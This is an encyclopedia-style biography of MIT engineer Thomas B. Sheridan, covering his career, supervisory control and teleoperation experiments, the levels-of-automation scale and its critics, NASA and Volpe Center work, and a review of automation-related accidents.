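# Thomas B. Sheridan: career, work on human-machine systems and views on automation

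## Education, MIT appointments, students and honors

Thomas B. Sheridan (born December 23, 1929, in Cincinnati, Ohio) is an American engineer and a professor emeritus at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where he earned his doctorate in 1959 and then spent nearly all of his academic career. His research concerns people in charge of machines that do part of the work themselves, such as an airliner on autopilot or a robot arm on the sea floor. Engineers know him mainly for two ideas, supervisory control and levels of automation. In supervisory control, a person sets goals, monitors a computer that runs the machine, and sometimes intervenes. Levels of automation form a scale from the human doing everything to the computer deciding and acting alone.

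Both ideas rest on Sheridan's view that some combination of people and automation does better than either alone. He stated it in *Automation*, a short essay for the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), where he called it "silly" to set astronauts against robots as if a space program had to pick one. He also wrote that automation had not replaced people and never would, but he gave no argument in the essay for that prediction. The claim about combinations can be tested, and he spent much of his career working out which combinations do well and at what tasks.

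### Human factors and human-machine systems

Human factors, also called ergonomics, is the study of how people's abilities and limits should shape the design of machines and work. Sheridan (2020), in *Forty-five years of man-machine systems*, an essay he wrote around 1985, traced the discipline to the Second World War. Factories were producing weapons and aircraft in record numbers, and the lives of the people operating them were at stake. Many of the machines did not fit their operators. Some displays were too hard to read, some workspaces were too small for large operators, and some controls were out of reach for small ones. Designers had also often skipped the more basic step of working out what the operator had to sense, decide and do.

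Government laboratories gathered what psychologists and physiologists already knew and ran experiments to fill the gaps. Some people called the work "knobs and dials engineering". By the end of the war, the work had corrected many of the design errors, and scientists took the methods back to their universities and companies. Sheridan says the aircraft industry was probably the first to take the subject seriously, because it had little tolerance for designs that led to pilot error. Car makers followed but put styling and marketing ahead of the advice. The nuclear power industry "discovered" human factors only after the accident at Three Mile Island.

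A human-machine system is a person and a machine analyzed together as one system with a common task. Older texts, including most of Sheridan's own, say "man-machine system". The reason for analyzing the two together came from control theory. Engineers already had equations for how a machine responds to a command, and in the 1940s researchers in Britain and the United States wrote similar equations for the person steering a tank or an aircraft. But people change their behavior to suit what they are steering. Duane McRuer and his colleagues showed in 1965 that an operator generally adapts to the machine so that the response of the pair stays roughly constant. When the same pilot flies a sluggish aircraft and then a lively one, the pilot's movements differ much more than the overall result. Engineers can therefore model the pair with more confidence than the person alone.

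According to Sheridan, the best of these models predicted human responses with 95 percent accuracy. That figure applies only to tasks in which a person tracks or steers something. The models were of little use for tasks like word processing or medical diagnosis, and from about 1970 the field turned to computers and cognitive science for help with those. Sheridan trained when the control equations were new, but most of his career came after their limits had become clear.

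### From Purdue to MIT

Sheridan earned a bachelor's degree in mechanical engineering at Purdue University in 1951. He had trained as a reserve officer, and during the Korean War the Air Force assigned him to its Aeromedical Laboratory in Dayton, Ohio. As a test subject there, he rode a centrifuge and an ejection seat and made parachute jumps. In HFES's *Fellow Profile*, he credits those tests for his fascination with the problems of people and machines.

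He then studied at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), in the Biotechnology Laboratory of John Lyman, a founder of the society that became HFES. He received his master's degree in 1954. MIT then let him put together a doctorate across departments, with psychology courses from Harvard, and awarded him the ScD in 1959. Academic Tree's *Thomas B. Sheridan*, an entry in an online genealogy of researchers, lists Henry Paynter as his adviser.

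The thesis was titled *Time-variable dynamics of human operator systems*. "Dynamics" here means the relation between what an operator perceives and the control movement that follows. The simplest models treat this relation as fixed, so the same error on the display always produces the same correction. Sheridan studied the case in which the relation changes over time, as one would expect when a person is learning, tiring, or noticing that the machine has begun to behave differently. This is close to the problem of adaptation that McRuer's group addressed six years later.

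When HFES asked him for his significant contributions, Sheridan put models of preview control first, ahead of supervisory control and the levels of automation. In preview control, an operator can see part of what is coming, as a driver sees a bend in the road, and can act before any error builds up.

### Posts and laboratory

MIT appointed Sheridan assistant professor of mechanical engineering in 1959, associate professor in 1964 and full professor in 1970. In 1984 he became professor of engineering and applied psychology, a title that matched the degree he had designed for himself 25 years earlier. He received a second appointment, in aeronautics and astronautics, in 1993.

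In 1995 he became Ford Professor of Engineering. The Ford Foundation had endowed these chairs in 1960 for outstanding senior faculty, and MIT had seven of them, according to MIT News' *Sheridan appointed to Ford Professorship*. By then he had taught subjects from the basic mechanics of solids to models of man-machine systems. He also took part in projects at MIT's Center for Transportation Studies and its Research Laboratory of Electronics. He spent sabbaticals at Berkeley, Stanford, Delft in the Netherlands, Kassel in Germany and Ben-Gurion University in Israel. Delft also gave him an honorary doctorate.

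Sheridan's research was based in a laboratory he directed, which was first called the Man-Machine Systems Laboratory and later the Human-Machine Systems Laboratory. The older name appears in the biography printed with *The IEEE Systems, Man, and Cybernetics Society* (Palmer, Sage and colleagues, 1992), a history that Sheridan co-wrote. MIT was using the newer name by February 1995. The word "man" was falling out of use across the field. Palmer and colleagues counted the words in the titles of 237 papers published in the society's journal from January 1990 to April 1992, and found "man" once and "human" seven times. They also sorted the papers by subject and put only 14 under human functioning in systems, compared with 68 under mathematical modeling and simulation.

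Sheridan's laboratory combined experiments, mathematical models and design to improve human performance and safety. *Thomas B. Sheridan*, a staff profile from the Volpe Center, the federal transportation research center where he later worked, lists the applications as air, space and undersea robotics, nuclear power, medical systems, arms control and virtual reality. The 1992 biography adds individual and group decision-making and the social effects of automation.

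### Students

William R. Ferrell was the first of Sheridan's students to become an important collaborator. They studied how people operate a remote machine when feedback is delayed, and co-wrote the field's standard textbook. Ferrell also co-edited, with John Warfield, the first issue of *IEEE Transactions on Systems, Man, and Cybernetics* in January 1971. William Verplank, another doctoral student, co-authored the work on levels of automation with Sheridan.

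Daniel Whitney finished at MIT in 1968 and William Rouse in 1972. Rouse was secretary of the IEEE Systems, Man, and Cybernetics Society in both years that Sheridan, his former teacher, was president, and was president himself in 1982 and 1983. He won the society's Norbert Wiener Award in 1986, five years before Sheridan did. When Sheridan chaired the National Research Council's *Workshop on Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, Rouse took part as a member of a center for man-machine systems research at the Georgia Institute of Technology, so the subject had by then become established at a second engineering school.

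Dana Yoerger applied his MIT training to oceanography, and Michael Massimino became a NASA astronaut. In his HFES profile, Sheridan counted "3 current astronauts" among his graduate students but did not name them. Massimino is the astronaut whom the academic genealogies connect to him.

In 1977 the society gave Sheridan the Paul M. Fitts Award, which honors contributions to the education and training of human factors specialists. Lyman, his teacher at UCLA, had received it in 1971.

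### Books, journals and society offices

MIT Press published *Man-Machine Systems*, Sheridan's textbook with Ferrell, in 1974. Its subtitle, "information, control and decision models of human performance", fairly describes the field's work since the mid-1950s. Researchers had been trying to model people with mathematics that engineers had developed for radios, servomechanisms and military planning. MIT News called the book "a seminal contribution to the field". In 1976 Sheridan and the German engineer Gunnar Johannsen edited *Monitoring Behavior and Supervisory Control*, a title that shows how far his interest had moved from manual control to the monitoring of displays.

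*Telerobotics, Automation, and Human Supervisory Control* (1992) is the main statement of his mature work. A telerobot is a teleoperator (a machine with sensors and arms or wheels that a person controls from a distance) that also carries out tasks by itself for short periods under that person's supervision. Sheridan co-edited *Perspectives on the Human Controller* in 1997 and published *Humans and Automation* in 2002. He published two more books in his eighties: *What Is God? Can Religion Be Modeled?* (2014), which extended his interest in modeling well beyond engineering, and *Modeling Human-System Interaction* (2016).

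In March 1968 Sheridan edited the first issue of *IEEE Transactions on Man-Machine Systems*, a journal of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). By 1995 he was senior editor of *Presence: Teleoperators and Virtual Environments*, an MIT Press journal.

The 1968 journal belonged to a small group inside the engineers' institute. Henry Birmingham had founded the group in the 1950s against the advice of his colleagues in the Human Factors Society. According to Palmer and colleagues, he and his allies had concluded that research on people would not affect hardware design without a closer link to engineers. The group took the name Man-Machine Systems in 1968. In 1970 it merged with a group for systems science and cybernetics, and the merged group became the Systems, Man, and Cybernetics Society.

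Accounts differ on whether Sheridan was the renamed group's first chair. According to the history he co-wrote, he held the post until Joseph Wohl took over in 1969. The IEEE SMC Society's *SMC-28 Officers* (2015) lists B. Manheimer as chair in 1968. Sheridan was later a vice president of the merged society in 1973 and its president in 1974 and 1975.

Much later, Sheridan was also president of the Human Factors Society, now HFES, which lists his term as 1990–1991 and Lyman's as 1967–1968. Birmingham's colleagues had wanted it to remain the field's only society, and the other society Sheridan led grew out of Birmingham's decision to ignore them.

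### Awards and later years

MIT held a celebration of his work in 1989, and the papers appeared in 1991 as the book *Robotics, Control and Society: Essays in Honor of Thomas B. Sheridan*. He was 61 that year, and most of his larger prizes came later. The table lists his main prizes. Its dates for the society prizes come from the HFES award rolls and the IEEE SMC Society's *IEEE SMC Wohl and Weiner Award Recipients 1980-2014* (2015).

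| Year | Honor | Awarding body |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | Paul M. Fitts Award | HFES |
| 1984 | Centennial Medal | IEEE |
| 1991 | Norbert Wiener Award | IEEE SMC Society |
| 1992 | Best Bulletin Article Award | HFES |
| 1995 | Membership | National Academy of Engineering |
| 1995 | Joseph Wohl Award | IEEE SMC Society |
| 1997 | National Engineering Award | American Association of Engineering Societies |
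| 1997 | Rufus Oldenburger Medal | American Society of Mechanical Engineers |
| 2000 | Arnold M. Small President's Distinguished Service Award | HFES |
| 2018 | Jerome H. Ely Human Factors Article Award, with Joachim Meyer | HFES |

The National Academy of Engineering elected Sheridan in 1995 as one of 77 new American members, six of them from MIT. His official citation, printed in MIT News' *NAE elects six faculty* (1995), credited him with helping engineers understand and support "human interaction with automated systems", and named undersea exploration, nuclear power and space aviation as the fields. It is the only one of the six MIT citations that mentions people, and the others are for work on subjects such as sonar signals, compressor aerodynamics and sailing vessels.

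He was emeritus by 2003, when Palmer, Sage and Sheridan (2003) updated their society's history in *The IEEE Systems, Man, and Cybernetics Society*. He continued his research after retiring, consulted on aviation safety and held a fellowship at the Volpe Center. At 88, he received the Ely award for the outstanding paper in the 2017 volume of the journal *Human Factors*. In 2019 he published an article on measuring trust in automation and, with Toshiyuki Inagaki, a critique of the car industry's definition of conditional driving automation. His 2016 review of human-robot interaction became one of the most cited papers in *Human Factors*, and he revisited its findings in an HFES webinar, *Research to Practice*, alongside a safety engineer from Amazon's robotics division. His page at MIT's aeronautics department (AeroAstro), *Thomas B. Sheridan*, still listed him as professor emeritus in April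 2026, when he was 96.

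## Supervisory control and levels of automation

Supervisory control grew out of the practical question of whether a person on Earth could work a robot arm on the Moon. A radio signal takes about 2.6 seconds to get there and back by the shortest path. In *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, a master's thesis that Sheridan supervised, Black (1970) put the round trip through relay satellites at five to six seconds. After moving a control, the operator must wait that long to see any change on the screen.

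A delay like this slows the work and makes the arm harder to steer. People steer by correcting the error they see, but here that error is several seconds old. An operator who keeps pushing the arm to the left may be correcting an error that an earlier push already fixed. The arm then overshoots, and the next correction overshoots the other way.

### Moving and waiting

In *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, Sheridan and Ferrell (1963) measured how people controlled a remote manipulator with a transmission delay. Subjects had to grasp a small block using a very simple manipulator that moved in two directions and closed its jaws. The delays were 0, 1.0, 2.1 and 3.2 seconds.

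People coped with transmission delay better than some engineers had expected. Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, found that most operators, without instruction, made a short movement, waited to see the result, and then made the next one. This "move-and-wait" strategy avoids overshoot because the operator sees the effect of each correction before making another.

It also makes the completion time easy to predict. In its simplest form, the prediction is:

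*T* = *T*₀ + *N* × (*r* + *d*)

Here *T*₀ is the time the task takes with no delay, *N* is the number of waits, *r* is the operator's reaction time (0.2 seconds in the 1963 work) and *d* is the delay. Suppose picking up a block takes 10 seconds with no delay, and the operator has to stop and look five times. The task then takes 10 + 5 × 3.2 = 26 seconds with a three-second delay and 41 seconds with a six-second delay.

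*T*₀ and *N* depend on the task and the person, not on the delay, so an engineer can measure them on a laboratory bench and work out how long the job would take on the Moon. *N* rises with difficulty because a long reach to a tight target takes more separate movements than a short reach to a loose one. At a six-second delay, a repair with 200 waits would involve over 20 minutes of waiting. It would still be possible, but at some point the waiting would be too long for anyone to want to work that way.

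Ferrell's manipulator was rudimentary, so Black repeated the test with an arm that had six directions of movement and copied the motion of the operator's hand. He produced the delay by threading one video tape through two recorders. The first recorded the picture and the second played it back from a head 26.25 inches further along, which at 7.5 inches per second gave a delay of 3.5 seconds. Three subjects stacked blocks, moved a peg from one hole to another and fitted a plate over a peg. Completion time again rose in proportion to the number of waits. The delay hurt performance most in the final positioning, which needed the most precision.

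### From operator to supervisor

Nobody can shorten *d*, but engineers can reduce *N* by letting the arm make several movements by itself between one look and the next. That requires sensors and a computer at the far end. Even a patient operator would need that computer for some events, because a grasped object that starts to slip will hit the ground before anyone on Earth sees it move.

McCandlish (1966), in *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation*, tried supervisory control on a PDP-1 computer with Sheridan as his adviser. The screen showed a block, a pair of fingers and a strip of ground with two holes in it. The subject could steer the fingers with two knobs or switch on one of three short programs: one to grasp and lift the block, one to search for the hole, and one to lower the block and release it. Three of McCandlish's friends spent several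 hundred hours on the experiments. McCandlish cautiously concluded that the supervisory mode had some advantages when the task was hard to do by direct control. He also saw that the richer the language for instructing a machine, the more work the person has to put into phrasing the instruction, a problem that remains.

According to McCandlish, several speakers at a 1964 seminar series had mentioned the need for some form of supervisory control of manipulators, so the term was not the MIT group's alone. Ferrell and Sheridan described the concept in full in "Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation", an article in *IEEE Spectrum* in October 1967. In 1969, Sheridan and Ferrell presented a paper on the subject, *Human Control of Remote Computer-Manipulators*, at the first International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence.

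By the late 1970s Sheridan's laboratory had a precise definition of supervisory control. The machine has its own sensors, motors and computer, and it makes decisions alone only for short periods and under restricted conditions. The person monitoring it from a distance can intervene by reprogramming it or operating it directly.

In direct remote control, the operator's signals go straight to the arm and the sensor signals come straight back, so the person has to make every correction. Supervisory control adds a fast loop at the far end, where the computer reads the sensors and adjusts the arm, and leaves the person in a slower loop around it. A fully autonomous machine has only the fast loop, with nobody to set its next goal or step in when it gets stuck.

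*Superman* (Brooks and Sheridan, 1979) takes the comparison with a human supervisor literally. A supervisor plans what subordinates will do, teaches them how, monitors them, corrects them, and trusts them with the rest. The report also quotes Sheridan on why a person is needed: engineers automate the predictable parts of a job and rely on the supervisor to deal with "what we don't understand".

### The SUPERMAN experiments

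Supervisory control outperforms direct control more easily when feedback is delayed, because delay makes direct control so slow. Thurston Brooks, a master's student of Sheridan's, tested the harder case, in which the operator sees everything without delay. His system, SUPERMAN, was meant for undersea work. It connected a six-jointed arm to a small computer and a panel of buttons, and the operator watched the arm on television.

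One of its programs took a nut off a bolt:

1. The operator brings the hand to the nut and presses a button. The computer measures all later positions from this one, so the same program works for a nut at any angle.
2. The hand grips the nut, gives it half a turn and pulls back.
3. If the pull meets more than a set force, the nut is still on the bolt. The hand moves back in, lets go, returns to its first position and repeats step 2.
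4. If the pull meets less force than that, the nut is free. A second program then drops it in a box, whose position the computer already has.

The operator found the nut and lined up the hand, because those steps varied, and the computer did the part that was the same every time. The operator could also take control in the middle of a run by pulling on the control arm. By then the control arm and the working arm would be in different positions, so the computer kept the mismatch at first, to stop the working arm from jumping, and then removed it gradually.

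Brooks and Sheridan chose six tasks: fetching a tool, returning it, removing a nut, sorting blocks into buckets, opening or closing a valve, and digging. They compared supervisory control with four manual modes. Two of these were rate controls, in which switches or a joystick set the arm's speed. In the other two, the working arm copied the position of a "master" arm in the operator's hand, with or without force feedback, which lets the operator feel what the arm is touching. The full design required 1,120 runs, but shortcuts reduced the number to 680.

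In *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation*, Brooks and Sheridan concluded that supervisory control outperformed every manual mode except the master arm with force feedback, which was slightly faster but more prone to errors. The longer 1979 report shows less consistent results across tasks.

| Task | Speed of supervisory control |
|---|---|
| Fetching a tool | Faster than all modes except force feedback |
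| Returning a tool | Faster than all modes except force feedback |
| Removing a nut | Faster than all modes except force feedback |
| Sorting blocks | Slower than both master-arm modes, faster than both rate modes |
| Working a valve | Faster than every mode with one camera view, but only faster than the more complex modes with two |
| Digging | Slower than both master-arm modes, faster than both rate modes |

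Supervisory control reliably outperformed switches and joysticks, but its results against a good master arm were mixed. On some tasks it led to only slightly fewer errors than the force-feedback arm, and Brooks and Sheridan thought the difference for fetching a tool probably would not be statistically significant. Supervisory control also introduced a new type of error, in which subjects pressed the wrong button and sent a block to the wrong bucket.

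There were only seven subjects. Three of them did each of the first four tasks, and only Brooks, who had built the system and had over 200 hours of practice, did the valve and the digging. Brooks calculated the supervisory times for the nut and the valve rather than measuring them. For the nut, he added the time a subject took to reach it by hand to the fixed time the computer needed to remove it. This is reasonable if the handover takes no time, but it leaves out any hesitation before the subject presses the button.

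No run included a delay. Brooks had planned tests with one but did not have the equipment ready in time. He and Sheridan argued that this made the comparison a worst case for supervisory control, since a delay could only hurt the manual modes. The delay experiments of the 1960s support the claim that delay hurts manual control, but the SUPERMAN runs did not measure by how much.

They also offered an explanation for the force-feedback result. The computer could in principle copy the best human movement and do at least as well, but it spent time on calculations and followed rigid paths, while people ran one movement smoothly into the next. Fatigue may have favored the computer in longer work, though the evidence comes from an unplanned comparison and is only suggestive. Subjects complained of tiredness and boredom during the manual runs and needed rests, but did the supervisory runs back to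 back.

### The ten levels

While Brooks was building SUPERMAN, Sheridan was working with William Verplank on a 188-page review for the Navy. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) covered sensors, control hardware, programming languages and models of the operator. It also contained a ten-step list of ways to divide a decision between a person and a computer. Engineers who have never read about undersea vehicles know the list, mostly in the wording that Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens gave it in 2000, which is roughly as follows.

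| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the human decides and does everything |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of alternatives |
| 3 | Narrows the alternatives to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves |
| 6 | Gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only if asked |
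| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the human |

The list let people discuss automation as a matter of degree, whereas before they had tended to argue over whether a job should be automated. The most important step is probably from level 5 to level 6, because at level 6 the computer goes ahead even if the human is distracted, while at level 5 nothing happens.

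The levels do not all measure the same thing, however. Levels 2 to 4 concern how many options the human sees, 5 and 6 concern permission, and 7 to 9 concern what the computer tells the human afterwards. SUPERMAN is hard to place on this scale. The operator finds the nut without help, which is level 1. The computer then removes it without asking about each turn, which looks like level 7, but the operator is watching and can grab the arm at any moment, which no level mentions.

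Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens addressed part of this problem in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000) by dividing a task into four functions (acquiring information, analyzing it, deciding, and acting), each with its own level of automation. The original scale had mainly covered deciding and acting.

The User Request Evaluation Tool, which American controllers used for air traffic between airports, shows the benefit of rating each function separately. It used flight plans and radar tracks to predict aircraft paths and warned of conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead. A controller could enter a possible route change and see whether it would cause a new conflict. The tool therefore rates high on acquiring and analyzing information. It rates low on deciding, because the controller had to think of the solution, and at level 1 on acting, because the controller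 still had to clear the change with the pilot. On the single scale it would rate only level 1 or 2, which doesn't reflect how much it automated acquiring and analyzing information.

The single scale remained in use anyway. A nine-level version from 2014, written for people in air traffic control, placed the decision aids then being introduced at controllers' workstations between levels 2 and 5.

### Criticism

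The main objection to such scales is that they treat control as a fixed quantity, so that any control the computer gains is lost by the person. Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues argued in *Coactive Design* (2014) that designers should start from how people and machines depend on each other during a task. Each needs to see what the other is doing, predict what it will do next and be able to redirect it. Two systems at the same level can differ greatly in these respects. For example, a level 7 machine that reports in plain words is much easier to supervise than one that reports in error codes.

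This objection seems right to me as far as design goes, and the four-function version does not answer it.

Splitting a task into four functions shows more precisely what the human and the machine each do, but not how they keep track of each other.

Jamieson and Skraaning criticized the scales on different grounds. In their twenty years of realistic simulator studies of people running complex industrial processes, the models had done little to predict how well people performed. They wanted researchers to move from artificial laboratory tasks to the problems that designers face.

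Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defended the approach he had helped to create. His case rests on a trade-off in which routine performance tends to improve and workload to fall as automation takes over more of a task, and more of its later functions, but people cope worse when the automation fails. He argued that a model of this trade-off, simplified or elaborated as needed, could still be useful in design. The two positions are less opposed than they look, because a trade-off can hold on average across many experiments and still predict little about a particular control room.

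Sheridan's contributions to the dispute included a critique of the Society of Automotive Engineers' scale, which grades driving automation in five levels above zero. In *A critique of the SAE conditional driving automation definition*, written with Toshiyuki Inagaki, Sheridan (2018) objected to the third level, at which the car does all the driving within a limited domain but the driver must take over on request. The level describes the car's share of the work well enough, but the handover is dangerous because someone who may have had nothing to do for an hour must suddenly drive.

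### Levels for AI agents

Designers of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, face the same question of how much to hand over. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), K. J. Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang proposed five levels, each named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The approver level is close to Sheridan and Verplank's level 5. Feng and colleagues treat the level as a design choice separate from the agent's ability, so a very capable agent can still run at a low level of autonomy.

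Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), graded agents by how much control over the program passes to the AI model, and argued that the risks to people increase as they give up more control. Both proposals use a single scale again, so they have the same problem that led to the four functions in 2000. A single level cannot describe an agent that can search a mailbox freely and draft a reply unasked but needs approval to send it.

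## Work for NASA, the FAA and the Department of Transportation

Sheridan and Verplank wrote their list of levels of automation for the Navy, but most of Sheridan's other documented government work was for NASA or the Department of Transportation. He did some of this work as a committee member and the rest as a researcher. The research is easier to credit to him, because a committee's recommendations belong to all its members.

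### The Sagan study group

In June 1977 NASA set up a Study Group on Machine Intelligence and Robotics under the astronomer Carl Sagan. Sheridan was a member, along with the psychologist Donald Norman and two artificial intelligence researchers from MIT, Marvin Minsky and Patrick Winston. Most of the other members were computer scientists or engineers. William Ferrell, Sheridan's former student, contributed to the workshops.

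NASA asked the group to find uses for machine intelligence and robotics in its missions, estimate the benefits, recommend research programs, and improve communication between NASA and outside laboratories. The members put in about 2,500 hours by the end of 1978. They published their conclusions in an executive summary, NASA's *Machine Intelligence and Robotics* (1979), and the supporting detail in a full report with the same title (1980).

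The group concluded that NASA was 5 to 15 years behind the leading edge of computer science. Its installations still ran programs from punched cards. The computer on the Voyager spacecraft had so little memory that scientists had to give up many targets at Jupiter and its moons. The group attributed much of this to caution. Mission directors preferred computers that had already flown, and because most missions took five to ten years to prepare, obsolete machines could stay in use for a decade. NASA's 40-member advisory committee on space technology had no computer scientists.

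The group recommended that NASA do its own research in computer science, put modern computers on its spacecraft, and design missions flexibly enough to use technology that arrived later. It also wanted an office for computer science at NASA headquarters, with an initial budget of at least $10 million a year.

The argument in the full report's chapter on human operators is close to Sheridan's. Research on pilots had worked well for continuous steering, but computers were turning operators into managers or supervisors, a role nobody understood well. NASA's life scientists mostly studied medicine and biology, and its engineers mostly aeronautics, so research on operators tended to "fall between the cracks". The group asked NASA to develop supervisory control of robots in space.

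A radio signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars, for example, so a rover driven by the move-and-wait method would stand idle most of the time. According to NASA's summary, such a rover would work 4 percent of the time, compared with at least 80 percent for one with adequate robot technology. The summary gave no calculation for either figure, but the long delay makes a large gap plausible.

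The members described their conclusions as a consensus with occasional dissent, so the text doesn't show how much of the chapter Sheridan wrote. He probably disagreed with some of the summary. One passage predicted that robots "would largely supplant the need for manned missions", the kind of contest between people and robots that he called silly. The full report also adopted the economist Herbert Simon's conclusion that there was little evidence of growing alienation among workers. In his own writing, Sheridan was much more worried about alienation.

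The accident at Three Mile Island happened while the group was finishing its work. One possible remedy was to turn a valve in a chamber under two meters of highly radioactive water. The operating company later recruited "jumpers", short people who would accept high doses of radiation for good pay. The group suggested keeping general-purpose robots at nuclear plants for such jobs.

The two reports record what the group recommended, and they are not evidence that NASA followed the advice.

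### The Committee on Human Factors

Sheridan also chaired the Committee on Human Factors of the National Research Council, which advises the federal government. The Volpe Center's *Dr. Thomas B. Sheridan, National Expert* lists the post without dates. In 1987 the council held a symposium on automated and robotic space systems, and Sheridan's *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics* set out the research he thought space work needed. He wrote that the understanding of how people and computers cooperate was still "very primitive".

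Force feedback, which had been very useful in the SUPERMAN experiments, was one of the unsolved problems. When transmission is delayed, the force reaches the operator's hand late and moves the control when it should not, which makes the arm unstable. Sheridan suggested sending back only large or unexpected forces, and only briefly, while weakening or cutting off the operator's commands.

He had more to report on predictor displays, which give the operator something to steer by during the delay:

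1. The operator's command goes to the distant arm and, at the same time, to a computer model of the arm on Earth.
2. The model responds at once, and the computer draws the predicted position as a stick figure over the delayed television picture.
3. The operator corrects the movement by watching the stick figure, and stops to wait for the real picture only now and then.

This reduces the number of waits in Ferrell's formula without giving the arm any intelligence of its own. Sheridan and a colleague had demonstrated it for an arm in 1984, but nobody had yet done so for an arm on a moving vehicle. The method also depends on the model, and a stick figure can show where the arm should be but not that the object has slipped out of its grip.

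Sheridan also had more basic questions, such as whether one person should control both a vehicle and its arm or two people should share the work. Experiments with simple tracking tasks suggested that one person has great difficulty controlling several independent things at once. But an arm and the vehicle carrying it are not independent, and he found surprisingly little research on that case.

### Sharing tasks during a landing

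In his eighties, Sheridan returned to the division of work in flight with colleagues at MIT and elsewhere. He co-authored *Dynamic task allocation in operational systems* (Johnson, Oman and colleagues, 2014), which reviewed systems where tasks pass back and forth between people and automation as conditions change. Researchers had tried this in laboratories, but it was unclear how much working systems used it. The paper took the two pilots of an airliner as its model. One flies while the other monitors, and they have to coordinate as they divide the work during an approach and landing.

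A handover can overload the person who receives the task. In *A Closed-Loop Model of Operator Visual Attention, Situation Awareness, and Performance*, Johnson, Duda, Sheridan and colleagues (2017) modeled this for a simulated lunar landing in which control passes from the autopilot to the pilot. The model combines three older ones. The first represents how the pilot estimates the vehicle's state, and the second, McRuer's, how the pilot steers. The third predicts where the pilot looks, based on how much an instrument stands out, how much effort it takes to look at, how often it is likely to show something new, and how much it matters.

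The new element in the model was the pilot's uncertainty. The longer a pilot goes without looking at an instrument, the less certain the pilot is of what it shows, and this uncertainty prompts the pilot to look again. When the pilot starts steering by hand, the steering instruments take up more attention, and uncertainty about everything else grows. The team defined that growth as a loss of situation awareness, which gave engineers a way to calculate what had been a vague concept.

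The model's predictions of how pilots divided their attention were, on average, within 3.6 percent of the measured shares for every instrument. The team had built the model to explain that same experiment, so this close match is weaker evidence about other vehicles or pilots.

Sheridan's connection with NASA is looser in this case than for the study group. *Marquez, J.J*, a publication list from the MIT Human Systems Laboratory, includes a talk on supervisory control of a lunar lander at a 2012 NASA workshop. Several of Sheridan's co-authors gave the talk, but he is not listed with them.

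### The Volpe Center and driver distraction

After he left MIT's active faculty, Sheridan worked as a Senior Transportation Fellow at the John A. Volpe National Transportation Systems Center, the Department of Transportation's research center in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which also does studies for other agencies. According to the center, he led or supported projects on human-automation interaction in aviation, on driver distraction and on rail safety. He also chaired the human factors committee of ITS America, an association that promotes the use of computers and communications in transportation.

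His main contribution on driver distraction was theoretical. In a 2004 article, he treated driving as two control loops, one for keeping the car in its lane and one for keeping its speed and distance. In each loop the driver sets a goal, senses the situation, decides on a response and moves the controls, and the car responds. A distraction is a disturbance to some part of the loop. A phone call might take the driver's eyes off the road, or it might only slow the driver's decision.

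Sheridan modeled a driver who looks back and forth between the road and a device as a controller that receives samples instead of a continuous signal. At 60 miles an hour, a car travels 176 feet during a two-second glance away from the road, and the driver has to steer over that distance from memory and expectation. This is fairly safe on a straight, empty road because the driver has already seen what is coming. On a bend or in traffic, what the driver last saw goes out of date much sooner. A two-second glance can therefore be harmless or very dangerous, and a rule based only on the length of the glance does not account for the difference.

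The article offered a framework rather than an experiment. The *Preface to the Special Section on Driver Distraction* (2004) introduced it as the theoretical contribution to a set of papers on distraction. Parnell, Stanton and Plant (2016) counted it among the influential models of driver distraction, but added that researchers still had no universally accepted model or definition of distraction.

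### A review of automation failures

Sheridan's best-documented study at Volpe is a review of accidents that he wrote with Eric Nadler in 2005 and 2006. NASA's Airspace Systems Program paid for it, to inform the design of the Next Generation Air Transportation System, a plan to modernize American air traffic control. *A Review of Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned* (Sheridan and Nadler, 2006) summarizes 38 failures, although the number given in the abstract is 37. Twenty involved aircraft, six involved other vehicles, five involved industrial plants, and seven involved other things, including a hospital's morphine pump and a video recorder's remote control. Sheridan and Nadler judged how far design, procedures, management and training had contributed to each failure.

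In two of the aircraft cases, the autopilot masked a problem until it reached its limit. A China Airlines 747 lost an outer engine near California in 1985, and the autopilot countered the resulting roll. The pilot, who did not have his hands on the controls, missed the few signs of this. When the autopilot reached its limit, the aircraft rolled and dived, and he regained control at 9,500 feet. In 1994, ice built up unevenly on the wings of a Simmons Airlines ATR-72 near Chicago. The autopilot again held the aircraft level until it reached its limit, but this one then switched itself off. The aircraft rolled sharply, and the crew could not recover.

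Two other crews did not know that the automation had stopped controlling altitude or speed. In 1972 the crew of a Lockheed L-1011, busy with a faulty indicator light, did not notice that the autopilot was no longer holding altitude, and the aircraft descended into the Everglades. Designers made later autopilots sound or flash a warning when they disconnected, but did not apply the lesson to the automatic throttle of an Airbus A300. Some two decades after the Everglades crash, that throttle disengaged off the Florida coast, and the only signs were a display that changed from green to amber and a button light that went out. The aircraft slowed to almost 40 knots below the speed that the pilots had set, and stalled.

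Sheridan and Nadler assigned all four causes to only one case, Three Mile Island. They thought nearly every case resulted from poor design of the whole system rather than random failure by a person or a machine. In their view, automation turns the person into a supervisor, and the root mistake was to think that it removes people and, with them, human error. They ranked better design first among the remedies and training second. They put warnings near the bottom because people who see too many learn to ignore them.

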